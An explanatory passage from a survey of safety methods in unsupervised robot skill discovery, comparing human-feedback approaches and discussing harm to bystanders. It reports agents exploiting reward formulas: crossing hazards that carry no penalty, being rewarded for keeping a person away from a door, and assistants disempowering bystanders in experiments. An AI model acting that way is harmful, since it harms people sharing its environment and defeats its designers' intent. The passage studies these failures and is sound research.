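None of the three multipliers can go below zero, so an unsafe step earns no reward but is not penalised. Suppose a hazardous strip ten steps wide lies between a robot and open, safe floor, and the skill code points across it. The robot earns nothing if it stops at the edge. If it crosses, it earns nothing for ten steps and then up to 1 per step on the far side, so it does best by crossing. An explicit cost such as URSA's would deter it. The tests of DoDont and FoG that made one side of the floor unsafe could not expose this weakness, because no safe ground lay beyond the hazard. COLLIE's ant stayed out of the hole, but it could presumably walk round it.

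### Learning from people's judgements

HaSD adds a second reward instead of scaling the first. A person sees two short clips of the robot and chooses the better one. A network learns a reward $\hat r$ that explains the choices, on the assumption that the probability of preferring clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the clips' total rewards. If the network gives the clips totals of 2 and 1, it predicts that the person will choose the first one 73% of the time. The agent then maximises

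$$r = \alpha\,\hat r(s,a) + (\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$$

A larger weight $\alpha$ gives skills that people like better but that vary less. Hussonnois and colleagues warn that $\alpha$ must never be negative, because the agent would then discover skills contrary to human values. To steer an agent away from harmful behaviour, the network has to learn from human feedback which behaviour people consider harmful, and a negative $\alpha$ would reward the agent for that behaviour.

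Since nobody knows the best $\alpha$ in advance, Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a version that receives $\alpha$ as an input, so that a user can choose it later. The same agent can therefore produce both safe and unsafe skills. With $\alpha$ set to 0, its skills resembled LSD's, which go straight through the hazards, so its safety depends on who can change $\alpha$.

HaSD needs a fair amount of feedback. With 40 comparisons, it matched people's preferences no better than LSD did. Most experiments used a hand-written reward in place of a person. In a trial with human feedback, the researchers supplied 1,400 comparisons in about an hour and got results close to those from the hand-written reward.

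#### Naming behaviours instead of comparing them

Comparisons give little information when people want several kinds of skill, because neither running nor jumping is better in general. The same three researchers therefore proposed semantic labels in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*. A person watches one clip and names what it shows, such as "running", or marks it irrelevant. Part of the skill code assigns each skill to one of the wanted categories, and the agent's reward includes the log probability that a classifier gives that category. A skill assigned to running receives −0.11 from this term if the classifier gives running a probability of 0.9, and −2.3 if it gives 0.1. Dividing the codes evenly among the categories prevents too many skills from ending up in the easiest one.

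In a simple navigation test, HaSD's skills began to miss wanted regions once there were four or more, while the labelled version still covered them evenly. In a real trial, the researchers provided 400 labels in about 20 minutes. People and the simulated labeller disagreed on 30% of the clips, partly because the simulated labeller's hand-designed reward did not match human judgement.

The labelling also gives a rough measure of how often discovery produces what people want. Among randomly chosen clips, only 15% of the quadruped's and 2% of the hopper's showed one of the wanted behaviours, so the researchers had the method pick out likely examples for labelling.

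#### Feedback that arrives after the fall

Learning from preferences or labels is riskier on a real robot than in a simulator, because a person can judge a fall only after the robot has fallen. HaSD and the labelling method both begin with a period of discovery without human guidance, so that people have varied clips to judge, and COLLIE introduces its multiplier gradually. These methods can improve the final skills, but they do little to make early training safe. URSA applies its cost from the first step, although its critic also has to learn what leads to a fall.

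### Is it easier to forbid than to design?

All these remedies again rely on a person to decide how the robot should behave, which unsupervised discovery was meant to avoid. Kim and colleagues accept this, arguing that fully unsupervised methods are unsuitable for direct real-world use and that the next step is to use a little supervision that is easy to get.

Arguably, ruling out a few behaviors takes much less knowledge than designing skills. An engineer can forbid a quadruped from flipping without knowing how it should move its legs. The amounts of human input support this argument, but much of that input does more than rule out behaviors.

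| Method | Human input in the experiments | What it asks for besides avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|
| URSA | A rule for safe states and a reward | Walking forward steadily |
| DoDont | Eight videos by default | Running, or completing kitchen tasks |
| FoG | A short description or a pair of phrases | Sometimes a posture, such as twisted |
| COLLIE | About 40 labelled clips, or 100 with a camera | Sometimes moving towards preferred ground |
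| HaSD | Up to 1,400 comparisons in the human trial | Travelling far, or moving a box |
| Semantic labels | 400 labels in the human trial | A list of named behaviours |

In HaSD's box-pushing experiment, the simulated person preferred clips in which the box travelled as far as possible. HaSD's robots moved the box to more places than LSD's did, which is useful, but the preference amounts to a task reward. In the simulated-robot experiments with semantic labels, the wanted behaviours were the same tasks on which the researchers later tested the skills, so the agent learned about those tasks during the phase that was supposed to come before them.

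The reply holds up best for hazards that are easy to describe. Kim and colleagues and Yang, Moerland and colleagues both compared their methods with a hand-written score in place of METRA's distance. The hand-written score did best at keeping a cheetah off one side of the floor, where it was 1 on the safe side and 0 on the other. It did badly at preventing flips, a rule that is easy to state but was harder to turn into a reward that still produced running. That score rewarded running and subtracted a penalty for flipping, and Kim and colleagues think the two signals interfered with each other because learning to run sometimes makes the cheetah flip.

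Replacing a list of skills with a list of prohibitions creates a deeper difficulty, because anything the person didn't mention is then permitted rather than excluded. In the earlier example, "reach, grasp, lift" happened to keep the arm from sweeping a cup off the table, but a discovery method that penalised only collisions and falling would allow it. Hussonnois and colleagues raise a related objection, that safety-aware skill discovery cannot adapt to unsafe situations its user did not foresee. They propose having a person watch training and give feedback, but that person will catch only the harms that appear in the clips.

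Researchers also disagree about what to forbid. DoDont and FoG treat a flipping cheetah as a failure, whereas the semantic-label experiments count backflips among the cheetah's wanted skills. Both choices are reasonable, because the first group was thinking of a robot's hardware and the second of a benchmark with backflip tasks. Prohibitions therefore depend on the task more than the reply suggests, and a robot that never learned to roll might need to one day. Yang, Moerland and colleagues note that giving undesirable states no reward can restrict exploration too much.

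Forbidding unsafe behaviors takes less work than designing skills by hand, and it leaves the robot free to find its own gait. But a few prohibitions don't give the same protection as a short list of reviewed skills, and the guidance that worked best usually also specified what the robot should do.

### Harm to others who share the environment

The harms so far are mostly to the robot itself. An agent rewarded for influencing what happens may also take influence away from others. This risk is clearest with empowerment, the amount of control an agent has over what it later perceives, because its formula has no term for anyone else's control.

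Maximizing mutual information between skills and states can have the same effect. Suppose an agent has two skills, one that leaves a door open and one that leaves it shut. If nobody else touches the door, its position always reveals the skill, and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If a person who shares the room reverses the door 20% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.19, and if they reverse it half the time, it falls to zero. The agent can therefore raise its reward by keeping the person away from the door, even without a hostile aim, because the person's choices are noise to the discriminator. This follows from the formula, but skill-discovery experiments would not show it because they usually have only one agent in the environment.

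The nearest experimental evidence comes from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which places an assistant in a grid of movable boxes with a bystander and a user it tries to help. One version maximises the user's empowerment, and another infers the user's goal and helps with that. Depending on the condition, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of randomly generated settings.

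The assistant's form also mattered. An embodied assistant can move only the boxes next to it, while a non-embodied one can move any box.

| Assistant's objective | Embodied | Non-embodied |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the user's empowerment | 56% | 31% |
| Infer the user's goal | 61% | 58% |

The researchers suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to empower the user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident.

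Goal inference did no better than empowerment, and did worse when the assistant could move any box. On this evidence, the harm comes at least as much from serving one person in a shared space as from rewarding control. However, one kind of harm appeared only under empowerment. In the layouts with the most disempowerment, the bystander repeatedly tried to reach its goal and found the way blocked.

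The experiment is weaker evidence about skill discovery, because the assistant was increasing someone else's control and learned no reusable skills. Discovered skills usually form when nobody else is present. Human feedback during discovery can teach a robot not to roll or enter a marked area, but with no bystanders present, no clip will show it blocking one. A controller that later runs the same skills among people would depend on the task reward to protect them.
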